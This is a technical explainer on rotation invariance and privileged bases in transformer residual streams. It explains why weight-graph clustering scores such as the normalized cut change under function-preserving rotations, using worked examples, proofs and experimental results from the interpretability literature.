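# Rotation invariance and privileged bases in transformer residual streams: what they mean for clustering weight graphs

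## Residual streams, weight graphs and cluster scores

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its input. Every layer takes its input from that vector and adds its output back to it, so later layers can use what earlier layers computed. The vector's length ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in the largest.

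In many transformers, one can rotate the residual stream vector, rotate the weights that touch it to match, and get a model with exactly the same outputs but quite different individual weights. This complicates any method that looks for structure in the weights entry by entry, including methods that turn a network into a graph and measure how well the graph splits into clusters. How much this matters in practice depends on whether the architecture, the training or the data singles out certain axes, which form a privileged basis.

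Researchers want clusters because a network made of weakly connected parts would be easier to understand, one part at a time. They could also remove one part and leave the rest working. Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) tried this in *Modularity in Transformers* by deleting task-specific neurons from the language model Mistral 7B.

### What reads from the stream and what writes to it

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described a transformer as a set of components that read from the residual stream and write to it. A component reads by multiplying the stream by a matrix, and writes by multiplying a result by another matrix and adding the product to the stream.

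The token embedding is a table with one vector of width d for each token in the vocabulary, and it supplies the residual stream's initial value. A series of blocks follows, each with an attention layer and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The unembedding matrix maps the final stream to one score per vocabulary token, and the model uses these scores to predict the next token.

An attention layer contains several heads, the only components that move information between positions in the text. Each head has three read matrices, which produce a query, a key and a value at every position, each a short vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers. The head compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and how well they match determines how much of each value it takes. A write matrix maps the mixture back to width d. Programmers usually stack the results of all heads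 and multiply once by a large output matrix, because that is faster. Elhage and colleagues split this matrix into one block per head and showed that the layer's output is the sum of the heads' outputs, so each head counts as a separate component.

An MLP layer processes each position separately. If x is the stream at that position, the layer computes W_out σ(W_in x), where W_in is the read matrix, W_out is the write matrix and σ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry separately. The entries of σ(W_in x) are the activations of the hidden neurons, and a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron reads from the stream using one row of W_in and writes to it along one column of W_out. Many newer models use a gated variant, SwiGLU, in which a neuron multiplies two readings together, but each neuron still adds its activation times one fixed vector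 to the stream (*Weight Patching*, 2026).

Since all writing is addition, the stream after layer ℓ is a plain sum:

stream after layer ℓ = embedding + all attention outputs so far + all MLP outputs so far

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents the residual stream in this form. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) adds that components communicate across layers and positions only through the stream.

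The sum holds for pre-norm transformers. Nearly all transformers contain normalization steps, which rescale a vector to a standard size. The original design normalized the whole stream after each addition. Pre-norm models instead normalize the input to each attention and MLP layer, so both kinds of layer write their output directly to the stream, as *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (2024) explains. Normalization then affects only what a component reads, and one can merge most of it into the neighbouring read matrix. Whether a model has the exact rotation symmetry depends on how completely this merging works.

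### Coordinates and rotations

To illustrate rotation, suppose a stream with d = 2 holds the vector (3, 4). The two numbers are coordinates, which give the position of an arrow's tip along two axes. A set of axes is called a basis, and the same arrow has different coordinates in a different basis. The standard basis is the set of axes in which the model's files store the weights.

An orthogonal matrix R is one whose product with its own transpose is the identity. Multiplication by it preserves all lengths and angles. One example is

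R = [ 0.6 −0.8 ; 0.8 0.6 ]

with the semicolon between its two rows. It turns every vector by about 53 degrees and takes (3, 4) to (−1.4, 4.8). Both vectors have length 5. Reflections are orthogonal as well, and so is a simple reordering of the axes.

A neuron that reads this stream with weights (1, 0) receives 1·3 + 0·4 = 3. After the rotation, its weights are (0.6, 0.8), and it receives 0.6·(−1.4) + 0.8·4.8 = 3 again. Its input is the same, but it now has connections of similar strength to both coordinates instead of a connection to only one.

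### The weight graph and the normalized cut

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper et al., 2021) mostly studies networks without residual streams. The simplest is a freestanding MLP, a chain of layers in which each layer feeds only the next. Every neuron in the MLP is a node in its weight graph, including the input pixels and the output scores. Edges connect neurons in adjacent layers, and an edge's strength is the absolute value of the weight between the two neurons. The graph leaves out biases and neurons that have lost all their connections. For convolutional networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across an image, the nodes are channels, and an edge's strength is the sum of the absolute values in the filter slice between two channels.

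The score is the normalized cut, or n-cut. The degree of a node is the total strength of its edges, and the volume of a group is the sum of its nodes' degrees. For a division of the nodes into k groups,

n-cut = sum over the groups of (strength of edges that leave the group) / (volume of the group)

A low n-cut means that edges are strong inside the groups and weak between them. For example, suppose two input neurons, a1 and a2, connect to two hidden neurons, b1 and b2, with weight 5 on a1–b1 and a2–b2 and weight 1 on a1–b2 and a2–b1. Every node then has degree 6. If a1 is grouped with b1 and a2 with b2, each group has volume 12 and edges of total strength 2 leave it, so the n-cut is 2/12 + 2/12 = 1/3. If a1 is grouped with b2 and a2 with b1, the n-cut is 10/12 + 10/12 = 5/3. The n-cut divided by k is roughly the share of edge strength that leaves its group, which is one sixth for the first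 grouping and five sixths for the second.

To find the division with the lowest n-cut is an NP-hard problem, which means that nobody knows a fast method that works for every large graph. Spectral clustering solves an easier version:

1. Put the edge strengths into a symmetric matrix A and the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D, and form the normalized Laplacian L = D⁻¹(D − A).
2. Compute the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. (An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the factor.) Each eigenvector assigns one number to every node.
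3. Treat the k numbers of each node as a point in k-dimensional space.
4. Sort the points into k groups with k-means, an algorithm that places k centres and gives each point to the nearest.

In a graph with k entirely separate pieces, the k smallest eigenvalues are zero and the matching eigenvectors are constant on each piece, so all nodes of a piece land on the same point. Weak links between the pieces change this only a little, so the eigenvectors still help to find the pieces. In the four-neuron example, the first eigenvector has the same value everywhere. The second is +1 on a1 and b1 and −1 on a2 and b2, which gives the good division. Filan and colleagues scored a network by the n-cut of whatever division this procedure returned.

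### The shuffle test

They set k to 12. A raw n-cut is hard to interpret, since any unevenness in the weights makes a graph somewhat clusterable. They therefore compared each trained MLP with 50 copies in which they had randomly shuffled the entries within each weight matrix, which preserves each layer's distribution of weights. The Z-score is the network's n-cut minus the mean n-cut of the copies, divided by the standard deviation of the copies' n-cuts. If it is well below zero, the network is more clusterable than its distribution of weights would explain.

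The MLPs had four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. Filan and colleagues trained them on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) with Adam, a common optimizer, then pruned 90% of the weights. Before training, the n-cuts were between 10.2 and 10.4. A random assignment of nodes to 12 groups gives an n-cut of about 11. The table shows selected results, which are averages over five runs except for ResNet-50, a single downloaded network that they compared with 100 shuffles.

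| Network and data | Training | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | Runs below all copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | plain, unpruned | 10.02 | 10.17 ± 0.04 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST | plain, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 ± 0.03 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST | dropout, pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 ± 0.04 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST | L1 penalty, pruned | 10.06 | 2.72 ± 0.33 | 0 of 5 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | plain, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 ± 0.04 | 0 of 5 |
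| VGG (a larger CNN), CIFAR-10 photographs | dropout, pruned | 6.34 | 7.98 ± 0.21 | 5 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 photographs | plain, pruned | 8.13 | 3.60 ± 0.21 | 0 of 5 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet photographs | as published | 4.125 | 4.185 ± 0.001 | p = 0.01 |

On these averages, the pruned MLPs' n-cuts are about 10 standard deviations below those of their shuffled copies, or about 23 if training included dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step. The networks are still tangled in absolute terms, since an n-cut of 8.35 with 12 groups means that around 70% of the edge strength leaves its group. The ResNet-50 row shows that a large Z-score can come from a small difference. The network's n-cut is only 1.4% below the average of its copies, but the copies vary so little that this gap is tens of standard deviations.

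Training choices could also reverse the result. An L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero, produced MLPs far less clusterable than the same networks with their weights shuffled. With the related L2 penalty, some networks had n-cuts near zero because a few neurons had become disconnected from the rest, and the team retrained those networks until the score was clearly above zero. Retraining was sensible, but the need for it shows that a few neurons can dominate the score. The number of groups also mattered. In a check on pruned MLPs, most or all networks passed with 4, 7 or 10 groups, but none did with 2.

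The better evidence that the clusters are related to learning comes from networks trained on random data. Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on images of pure noise with random labels, and the MLPs failed to learn the labels. After pruning, the networks' n-cut was about 9.34, compared with 9.33 for their shuffled copies. When trained for longer on only 3,000 such images, networks without dropout could memorize the labels, and all ten had a lower n-cut than every one of their shuffled copies.

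An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), used 4 groups and 320 shuffles and found a similar pattern on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, however, only one of ten MLPs trained without dropout was more clusterable than all its shuffles, and five were less clusterable than all of theirs. The 2021 paper superseded this version, but the 2020 description of the trained networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense" also fits the later numbers.

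A low n-cut does not establish that the clusters perform different functions. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this by deleting a cluster's neurons in one layer and comparing the effect with that of deleting random groups of the same size. Unusually many clusters were important to accuracy, but the typical cluster often was not, and there was almost no sign that clusters specialized in particular image classes.

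This evidence is early and comes from small networks and image classifiers. Filan and colleagues tested no language models and left open whether their findings extend beyond image classification.

### From neurons to stream coordinates

Hidden neurons are a natural choice of node because the nonlinearity σ acts on each of them separately. ReLU, a common choice of σ, replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying ReLU to (3, 4) changes nothing, and rotating the result by the matrix R above gives (−1.4, 4.8). Rotating first and then applying ReLU gives (0, 4.8). Because the order matters, the next layer cannot in general undo a mixing of neurons applied before ReLU. It can undo a reordering, since ReLU commutes with a swap of entries, but reordering only relabels the graph's nodes and leaves the n-cut unchanged.

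With ReLU, one can still double all the weights into a neuron and halve all the weights out of it. This changes the edge strengths but not the output. When Filan and colleagues added a training penalty to make networks more clusterable, they rescaled every hidden neuron to a fixed size so that the resulting clusters would be meaningful. Under rescaling, each neuron remains the same neuron, with the same neighbours.

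The obvious way to extend the graph to transformers is to add the residual stream. Each of the d stream coordinates becomes a node shared by all layers, because coordinate 17 in the first layer is still coordinate 17 in the last. Each entry of a read matrix gives an edge from a coordinate to a neuron or to one channel of an attention head, and each entry of a write matrix gives an edge back. The embedding and unembedding matrices also give edges between coordinates and tokens. For image networks with skip connections, Hod and colleagues instead counted a unit that feeds several layers as a separate neuron for each layer.

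Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) built similar transformer graphs in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, but used them to trace individual computations rather than to compute n-cuts. Their nodes include neurons, attention channels, and the reads and writes of single stream coordinates, and every nonzero weight is an edge. A stream coordinate can be a meaningful node in such a graph. In one of their models, trained on Python code, coordinate 1249 carries the nesting depth of a list. But unlike ordinary training, their method sets all except the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero after every training step, down to about one nonzero weight in a thousand in their sparsest models, and this gives the stored axes a special role.

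In an ordinary transformer, every edge in the weight graph has a stream coordinate at one end, so every edge strength depends on the choice of axes for the stream. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 768 stream coordinates and 36,864 MLP neurons across 12 layers. No two of those neurons share an edge, so any path between them runs through stream coordinates.

No elementwise nonlinearity acts on the residual stream to fix the choice of basis. Elhage and colleagues point out that the stream does no processing of its own, which is unusual because even ResNets, the most similar common architecture, apply nonlinear functions to their residual stream or whenever a layer accesses it. The argument against mixing neurons, which relies on an elementwise nonlinearity, therefore does not apply to stream coordinates. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) avoids the issue by leaving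 the stream out of its graph, whose nodes are GPT-2's 144 attention heads. If a graph includes the stream coordinates, its clusters depend on axes that in theory are no more significant than any others, although Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that trained models depart from the theory.

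## When a transformer can be rotated without changing its function

Rotating every stream vector x to Rx, where R is any d × d orthogonal matrix, leaves a transformer's function unchanged if the read and write matrices are adjusted to match. Multiplying each write matrix on the left by R rotates its output before it joins the stream. Multiplying each read matrix on the right by Rᵀ cancels the rotation before the component does anything else.

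| Part of the model | Role | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding e and, if the model has one, position embedding p | write | Re, Rp |
| Query, key and value matrices of every head | read | W_Q Rᵀ, W_K Rᵀ, W_V Rᵀ |
| Output matrix of every head | write | R W_O |
| MLP input matrix (both of them in a gated MLP) | read | W_in Rᵀ |
| MLP output matrix | write | R W_out |
| Unembedding | read | W_U Rᵀ |
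| Bias b that a layer adds to the stream | write | Rb |
| All other biases | none | unchanged |

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) proved this for transformers with RMSNorm, a simple kind of normalization, and named it computational invariance. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo et al., 2026) gives the rules for pre-norm models in nearly the form above.

### The proof, from embedding to logits

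In its plainest form, RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries:

N(x) = x / rms(x), where rms(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

The sum of squares is the squared length of x, and a rotation preserves length, since (Rx)ᵀ(Rx) = xᵀRᵀRx = xᵀx. So rms(Rx) = rms(x), and therefore N(Rx) = R N(x). Implementations add a small constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero, but the equality still holds because x and Rx have the same sum of squares.

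The rest of the proof follows the stream through the model.

1. The original stream starts at x = e + p. The rotated one starts at Re + Rp = Rx.
2. In the original model, an attention head's query is W_Q N(x). In the rotated model it is W_Q Rᵀ N(Rx) = W_Q RᵀR N(x) = W_Q N(x), which is the same vector. The same holds for keys and values, so the head arrives at the same mixture m of values at every position.
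3. The original head adds W_O m to the stream and the rotated head adds R W_O m. The new stream is Rx + R W_O m = R(x + W_O m), the original result rotated.
4. Call the original stream at this point y. The MLP's neurons receive W_in Rᵀ N(Ry) = W_in N(y), so their activations h are the same as before, whatever the nonlinearity. The layer adds R W_out h, and the stream becomes R(y + W_out h).
5. Steps 2 to 4 apply to every later block in turn.
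6. If the original stream ends at z, the rotated one ends at Rz. The logits, which are the scores for the vocabulary tokens, are W_U Rᵀ N(Rz) = W_U N(z), as before.

The matrix R and the neuron from the previous section give a numerical example. The neuron received 3 from the stream (3, 4) both before and after the rotation, so with ReLU and no normalization its activation is 3 in both models. If it writes along (0, 1), the original stream becomes (3, 7), and a token whose unembedding row is (0, 1) gets a score of 7. In the rotated model, the stream starts at (−1.4, 4.8) and the neuron writes along (−0.8, 0.6), so the stream becomes (−1.4, 4.8) + 3·(−0.8, 0.6) = (−3.8, 6.6), which is (3, 7) rotated. The token's unembedding row also becomes (−0.8, 0.6), so its score is still 0.8·3.8 + 0.6·6.6 = 7.

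On a real computer, the outputs agree only up to rounding error. Anthropic rotated a trained model this way, and its loss barely changed.

### Why every layer needs the same rotation

Step 3 works because the old stream and the new contribution carry the same factor R. Suppose instead that the stream enters a layer as R₁x and should leave it as R₂(x + a), where a is the layer's original output. The layer then has to add

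R₂(x + a) − R₁x = R₂a + (R₂ − R₁)x

Changing the write matrix produces the first term. The second depends on the stream x, and the layer generally cannot produce it because its write matrix acts only on activations that have already passed through the layer. The two rotations must therefore agree, at least on every vector the stream takes at that point. Gong and colleagues conclude that the embeddings, all the layers and the unembedding must share one R. This also justifies using one set of stream nodes for all layers in a weight graph, even though the choice of axes may be arbitrary.

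They checked the condition on a randomly initialized transformer with about a million parameters by measuring the largest change in its next-token predictions. A shared rotation caused essentially no change. Giving every matrix its own random rotation changed the predictions significantly, though less than re-initializing the model did.

Ashkboos and colleagues used a different rotation at each layer to shrink models. They ran sample text through a network and found the directions in which the stream is largest on average at each layer (its principal components). They then rotated the stream so that these directions became the first coordinates, and deleted the last coordinates along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. Because the principal components differed between layers, they inserted a matrix into each skip connection, the path that carries the stream past a layer.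 This matrix, here written as R₂R₁ᵀ, turns R₁x into R₂x, which supplies the missing term. It multiplies the stream itself, so it cannot merge with the existing weights, and it adds some computation every time the model runs.

At a slicing level of 25%, the language models OPT 66B, Llama-2 70B and Phi-2 kept 99%, 96% and 87% of their performance on standard tasks without further training. A simpler scheme, which deletes the rows or columns with the smallest norm, raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) into the thousands after only a few deletions, compared with about 3 to 28 for the intact models. Rotation alone doesn't change a model's output, but it determines whether a method that works coordinate by coordinate succeeds.

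Van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, describes the same freedom as a gauge symmetry, the physics term for a redundancy in the mathematical description of a system. He too found that the skip connections require all layers to share one rotation, and that adding matrices to those connections would let each layer have its own. These matrices add exactly as many parameters as the new rotations make redundant, so the larger symmetry doesn't let the model compute anything new.

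### Folding the gains

N has no learned parameters. The proof would still hold with a single learned scale, because a number commutes with any matrix. But models such as Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 learn a separate gain for each coordinate. Their components read from G N(x), where G is the diagonal matrix of the gains g₁, …, g_d.

Such gains do not commute with most rotations. With gains (2, 1), and leaving out the division by the root mean square, applying the gains to the vector (3, 4) gives (6, 4), and applying R to that gives (0.4, 7.2). Applying R first gives (−1.4, 4.8), and the gains then give (−2.8, 4.8). The entry in row i and column j is g_i R_ij for GR and R_ij g_j for RG. These are equal only if g_i = g_j or R_ij = 0, so a rotation that commutes with the gains can mix only coordinates with equal gains.

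The solution, usually called folding, is to move the gains into the next read matrix. Since W_Q (G N(x)) = (W_Q G) N(x), one can replace W_Q with W_Q G and set every gain to one. The gains before an attention layer go into the query, key and value matrices of all its heads. Those before an MLP go into W_in, and those of the final normalization go into the unembedding. Folding doesn't change the model's function, and it leaves the normalization as plain N, so the proof applies. The rotated model's query matrix is then W_Q G Rᵀ. *QuaRot* (2024) and *DOTResize* (2025), two methods for making models more efficient to run, both fold the gains this way before transforming the stream.

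Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, identified which rotations preserve the function when the gains stay separate, as they are in a published model's files. He allows the gains to move with their coordinates, but the rotated model must still have one gain per coordinate, so R G Rᵀ must be diagonal for every normalization layer. If no two coordinates have the same gains in all the normalization layers, only signed permutations meet this condition. These reorder the coordinates and can flip their signs. Sweeney inspected five published models from the Llama 3.2, SmolLM2 and TinyLlama families. Within a single normalization layer, up to 345 coordinates shared their gain with another, but no pair matched across all of the layers. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, agrees that only some rotations are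 exact symmetries when the gains stay separate. He describes the others as approximate symmetries, with an error that depends on how widely the gains are spread.

Signed permutations would not affect cluster scores, since reordering only relabels nodes and edge strengths ignore signs. But the gains appear to fix the axes only when the file stores them separately from the read matrices. Folding them into those matrices preserves the function and makes every rotation available. Folding also changes the graph, since a coordinate with a gain of 3 gets read edges three times as strong. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) propose a general rule. If a quantity computed from a model's internal representation changes when the weights change but the function does not, it is a property of the parameterization, not of the model. By the same reasoning,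 an n-cut computed from unfolded weights describes one parameterization of the model. Whether trained gains still carry useful information about the axes is a separate empirical question.

### LayerNorm and the all-ones direction

LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, subtracts the mean of the entries before it divides by the root mean square. It then applies per-coordinate gains and adds a learned offset β. In matrix form,

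LayerNorm(x) = G N(Mx) + β, where M = I − (1/d) **1 1**ᵀ

and **1** is the vector whose entries are all one. Multiplying by M removes the part of x that lies along **1**.

The mean of a vector's entries depends on the axes, so mean subtraction treats one direction differently from all the others. For example, LayerNorm without gains subtracts the mean from (3, 4) to get (−0.5, 0.5), then rescales this to (−1, 1). Rotating the result gives (−1.4, −0.2). Rotating (3, 4) first gives (−1.4, 4.8). LayerNorm then subtracts the mean, 1.7, and rescales to (−1, 1), so the order changes the result. In general, a rotation R commutes with mean subtraction M only if R maps the all-ones vector **1** to itself or to −**1**.

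This restriction is mild in one respect. Specifying a rotation in d dimensions takes d(d−1)/2 numbers, which is 294,528 for GPT-2 small. A rotation that leaves **1** in place acts only on the remaining d−1 dimensions, and van Nierop's formula for these rotations gives 293,761. A model with folded gains would therefore keep nearly all of its freedom to rotate even if the mean were left untreated.

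The restriction disappears if the mean subtraction moves into the write matrices, as Ashkboos and colleagues showed. The full conversion has three steps:

1. Multiply all embedding vectors, write matrices and write biases by M on the left. The stream then always has mean zero.
2. Fold the gains into the next read matrices, as with RMSNorm.
3. Fold the offset into the biases of those read matrices, by adding Wβ to the bias that goes with W.

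The first step changes no output because every component reads the stream through a LayerNorm, which would have removed the mean anyway. The resulting model uses plain RMSNorm, so any rotation can be applied to it. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same conversion. The rotated model must keep using RMSNorm because its stream vectors no longer have mean zero along the new axes, and LayerNorm would subtract that mean.

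Two experiments differ on how much this matters without the conversion. Gong and colleagues replaced RMSNorm with LayerNorm in their small test model and found that a shared rotation still changed its predictions very little. Sweeney flipped the signs of randomly chosen coordinates in GPT-2, an orthogonal change that does not preserve **1**. The largest change in a logit was 105.8, compared with about one ten-thousandth when he applied permitted changes to other models. The difference probably comes from training. In a model with random weights, only about 1/d of the stream's squared length lies along **1**, and all the gains normally start at one. Training can move a model far from that state, so the GPT-2 result is the better guide to practice.

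Whether the gains can be folded into the weights also depends on where the model normalizes. *QuaRot* states the symmetry for pre-norm models, in which the vector scaled by the gains goes only to the layer that reads it. In the original post-norm design, that vector also continues along the skip connection, where no read matrix can absorb the gains. A model that normalizes a layer's output, with gains, just before adding it to the stream would have a similar problem, because moving the gains back into the write matrix would change the size by which the normalization divides.

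### Why the map has to be a rotation

Without normalization, any invertible matrix A could replace R. The writes would become AW and the reads WA⁻¹, and A⁻¹ would cancel A in the same way. Anthropic's informal argument that the stream has no special axes takes this form, since it considers only the matrices that read from and write to the stream.

With RMSNorm, a read matrix in the transformed model produces

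W A⁻¹ N(Ax) = W x / rms(Ax)

where the original produced W x / rms(x). The direction is right, but the size is off by a factor of rms(x) / rms(Ax), which usually differs from token to token. Suppose that A doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone. It stretches (3, 4) from length 5 to about 7.2 and (4, 3) from length 5 to about 8.5, so no fixed correction to W works for both. The factor is the same for all x only if AᵀA is a multiple of the identity, and then A is a rotation times a number. *DOTResize*, which needs general invertible matrices, splits each one into an orthogonal and a triangular factor. It applies the orthogonal factor before the normalization and the triangular one after it.

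The whole stream can be multiplied by a positive number c because N(cx) = N(x), apart from the effect of the small constant under the root. This requires multiplying the embeddings, write matrices and write biases by c and leaving the reads alone. Han defines the symmetry as rotations combined with uniform scaling. The scale cannot vary with depth, for the same reason that the rotation cannot. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) points out that a varying scale needs a multiplier on the skip connection, which an ordinary pre-norm model lacks. The paper also reports that rounding alone, in a common 16-bit number format, made the two models differ by about 3%, so numerical checks of such identities have to use 32-bit numbers.

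### Biases and tied embeddings

A bias on a read matrix is added after the rotation has cancelled, so it doesn't need to change. A bias on a write matrix is added to the stream, so it must be rotated too. Sweeney tested this by adding biases to the first layer of TinyLlama, a small model that normally has none there. When he reordered the stream's coordinates and flipped signs without transforming the new biases, some logits changed by as much as 10.1.

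Many models are tied, meaning they use one table as both embedding and unembedding. A rotation preserves the tie, because it turns a token's embedding vector e into Re and its unembedding row eᵀ into eᵀRᵀ, which is Re written as a row. Folding usually breaks the tie, because the gains of the final normalization go into the unembedding only and LayerNorm's mean subtraction goes into the embedding only. The converted model still computes the same function, but it has to store two tables, and in its weight graph the edges from a token into the stream no longer match the edges from the stream back to the token.

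### Symmetries inside the layers

Other weight changes within a single layer also preserve a transformer's function. One can reorder an MLP's neurons and rescale those that use ReLU. Sweeney traces the reordering symmetry to Hecht-Nielsen (1990). A gated neuron multiplies two readings, only one of which goes through a nonlinearity, so one can rescale the other and undo this in the neuron's write weights. But the weights cannot fully absorb a general rotation of the neurons, as *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes.

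The weights inside an attention head can be changed much more freely. A head compares a query W_Q x with a key W_K y through their dot product, xᵀW_QᵀW_K y. For any invertible D × D matrix A, where D is the head's width, replacing W_K with A W_K and W_Q with (A⁻¹)ᵀ W_Q leaves this dot product unchanged. Similarly, replacing W_V with B W_V and W_O with W_O B⁻¹ leaves the head's output unchanged for any invertible B, because the head only takes a weighted average of the values before applying W_O. RMSNorm does not restrict A and B, since it acts on the stream before any of these matrices do. Rotations are a special case, and *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) combines a rotation of the stream with separate rotations inside each attention layer. There the query, key and value biases must be rotated too, because they belong to the spaces that those rotations act on.

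Van Nierop counted the parameters these freedoms make redundant. For GPT-2 small, he found 1,473,409, or 1.3% of the model. By his formula, 293,761 come from rotating the stream and 1,179,648 from the heads.

Rotary position encoding, which many newer models use to represent word order, removes most of the query-key freedom. It groups the D entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The comparison becomes xᵀW_QᵀΘ(Δ)W_K y, where Θ(Δ) contains the rotations for two tokens at distance Δ. A preserves this comparison at every distance only if it commutes with all the rotations. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) explains that this leaves only a rotation and a positive rescaling within each pair. Each pair then has two free numbers, which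 gives D in total instead of D². *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) also derives this reduction. For a head of width 128, the count falls from 16,384 to 128. Van Nierop's figure of 201 million redundant parameters for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA does not include this restriction, which would lower it to about 118 million.

Rotary encoding is not applied to the values, so it does not restrict how they can be transformed. In models with grouped-query attention, where several query heads share one set of keys and values, the heads in a group must also share A and B.

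These symmetries affect any weight graph that has attention channels as nodes. The axes of a head's value space are as arbitrary as those of the residual stream, and so are the axes of its query-key space in a model without rotary encoding. With rotary encoding, each pair of query or key channels is well defined, but the two channels within it are not. MLP neurons are the only internal nodes in such a graph that all these symmetries preserve, apart from their order and, for some nonlinearities, their scale.

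## Why a cluster score changes when the function does not

The rotation symmetry leads to a short argument about any cluster score that uses stream coordinates as nodes:

1. Rotating the stream, together with all the matrices that touch it, gives a model with the same function.
2. The score can differ between the original model and the rotated one.
3. A property of the function has the same value in any two models that share the function.

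So the score is not a property of the function. The proof above establishes the first premise, a single example is enough to establish the second, and the third is true by definition. Gong and colleagues use the term "orbit" for the set of all weight settings that a symmetry connects. The score varies along an orbit of the rotation symmetry even though the function stays the same.

One could object that this argument would also count against using the n-cut on ordinary MLPs. Rescaling a ReLU neuron changes the n-cut but not the function, so an MLP's n-cut isn't a property of its function either. Besides, researchers usually want to know how a network computes its function, and two networks can compute the same function in different ways.

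A rotated model computes its function in the same way as the original. Every neuron and head behaves as before, and deleting a given neuron changes the output by the same amount. Only the coordinates of the stream vectors are different. Fixing the scale of every neuron removes the ambiguity from rescaling, but not the ambiguity from rotation, which replaces each coordinate node with a mixture of all of them.

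### Four wires and a Hadamard matrix

Suppose the stream has four dimensions. Four neurons each write to a different coordinate, and four neurons in a later layer each read from a different coordinate, all with weight 1. The graph has 12 nodes and 8 edges, which form four separate paths, each running from a writer through a coordinate to a reader. Splitting the graph into two groups of two paths cuts no edges, so the n-cut is 0.

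Now rotate the stream by

R = ½ · [ 1 1 1 1 ; 1 −1 1 −1 ; 1 1 −1 −1 ; 1 −1 −1 1 ]

The matrix in brackets is a Hadamard matrix, so its entries are all 1 or −1 and its rows are orthogonal. Dividing by 2 gives every row length 1, so R is orthogonal. *Model-Preserving Adaptive Rounding* (2025) describes how to build larger matrices of this kind by arranging four copies of a smaller one in a square, flipping the signs in the bottom right copy, and dividing by √2. Starting from the number 1 and doing this twice produces R.

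After the rotation, each writer writes along a column of R, and the matching reader reads along the same column. If the writers have activations (2, 0, 1, 0), the original stream is (2, 0, 1, 0). The rotated stream is twice the first column plus the third, which is (1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5). The first reader receives half the sum of these entries, which is 2. The third receives ½·(1.5 + 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5) = 1, and the other two receive 0, so all four readers receive the same values as before.

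Every writer and every reader now connects to every coordinate with strength ½, so the graph has changed completely. The table gives the sums for the same two groups of six nodes.

| | Original | Rotated, absolute weights | Rotated, squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | 8 of strength 1 | 32 of strength 1/2 | 32 of strength 1/4 |
| Degree of each writer or reader | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Degree of each coordinate | 2 | 4 | 2 |
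| Volume of each group | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Strength leaving each group | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| n-cut | 0 | 8/16 + 8/16 = 1 | 4/8 + 4/8 = 1 |

Sixteen of the 32 edges in the rotated graph run between the two groups, so half of each group's edge strength leaves it and the n-cut is 1. We would expect the same value from a division unrelated to the edges. With four groups, one per wire, the n-cut rises from 0 to 3. R can be reached from the identity by rotating gradually, so the rotations in between give the two-way split every n-cut value between 0 and 1.

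No other split of the rotated graph does better. Gallier (2013), in *Notes on Elementary Spectral Graph Theory*, writes the n-cut of a two-way split as the ratio Xᵀ(D − A)X / XᵀDX. The vector X has one value on every node in the first group and another on every node in the second, chosen so that its entries, weighted by degree, sum to zero. Among all nonzero vectors with that weighted sum, the smallest ratio is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the normalized Laplacian L, so no split can score below that eigenvalue. In the rotated graph, multiplying a vector by D⁻¹A replaces each coordinate's entry with the average of the neurons' entries, and each neuron's entry with the average of the coordinates' entries. If both averages are zero, then LX = X, which gives the eigenvalue 1. Ten of the twelve eigenvalues arise this way and the other two are 0 and 2, so the second-smallest is 1 and every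 split scores at least 1.

Squaring the weights is only a partial fix. Rotations preserve sums of squares, so each neuron keeps its degree, which becomes the squared length of its weight vector. The degrees of the coordinates can still change, although their total can't. In the example they stay at 2, but if the first wire had weights of 3 instead of 1, the squared degrees of the coordinates would be 18, 2, 2 and 2 before the rotation and 6 each after it. The n-cut can change even when every degree stays the same, as the last column of the table shows.

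### Why the shuffle test does not help

The shuffle test of Filan and colleagues doesn't correct for the choice of basis, even though it compares the rotated model with its own shuffled copies. In the rotated wire example, all the entries have the same absolute value, so every shuffled copy has exactly the same graph. The copies' n-cuts therefore have a standard deviation of zero, and the Z-score is undefined. The unrotated wires don't pass the test either, because most shuffled copies of such a sparse graph also fall into separate pieces.

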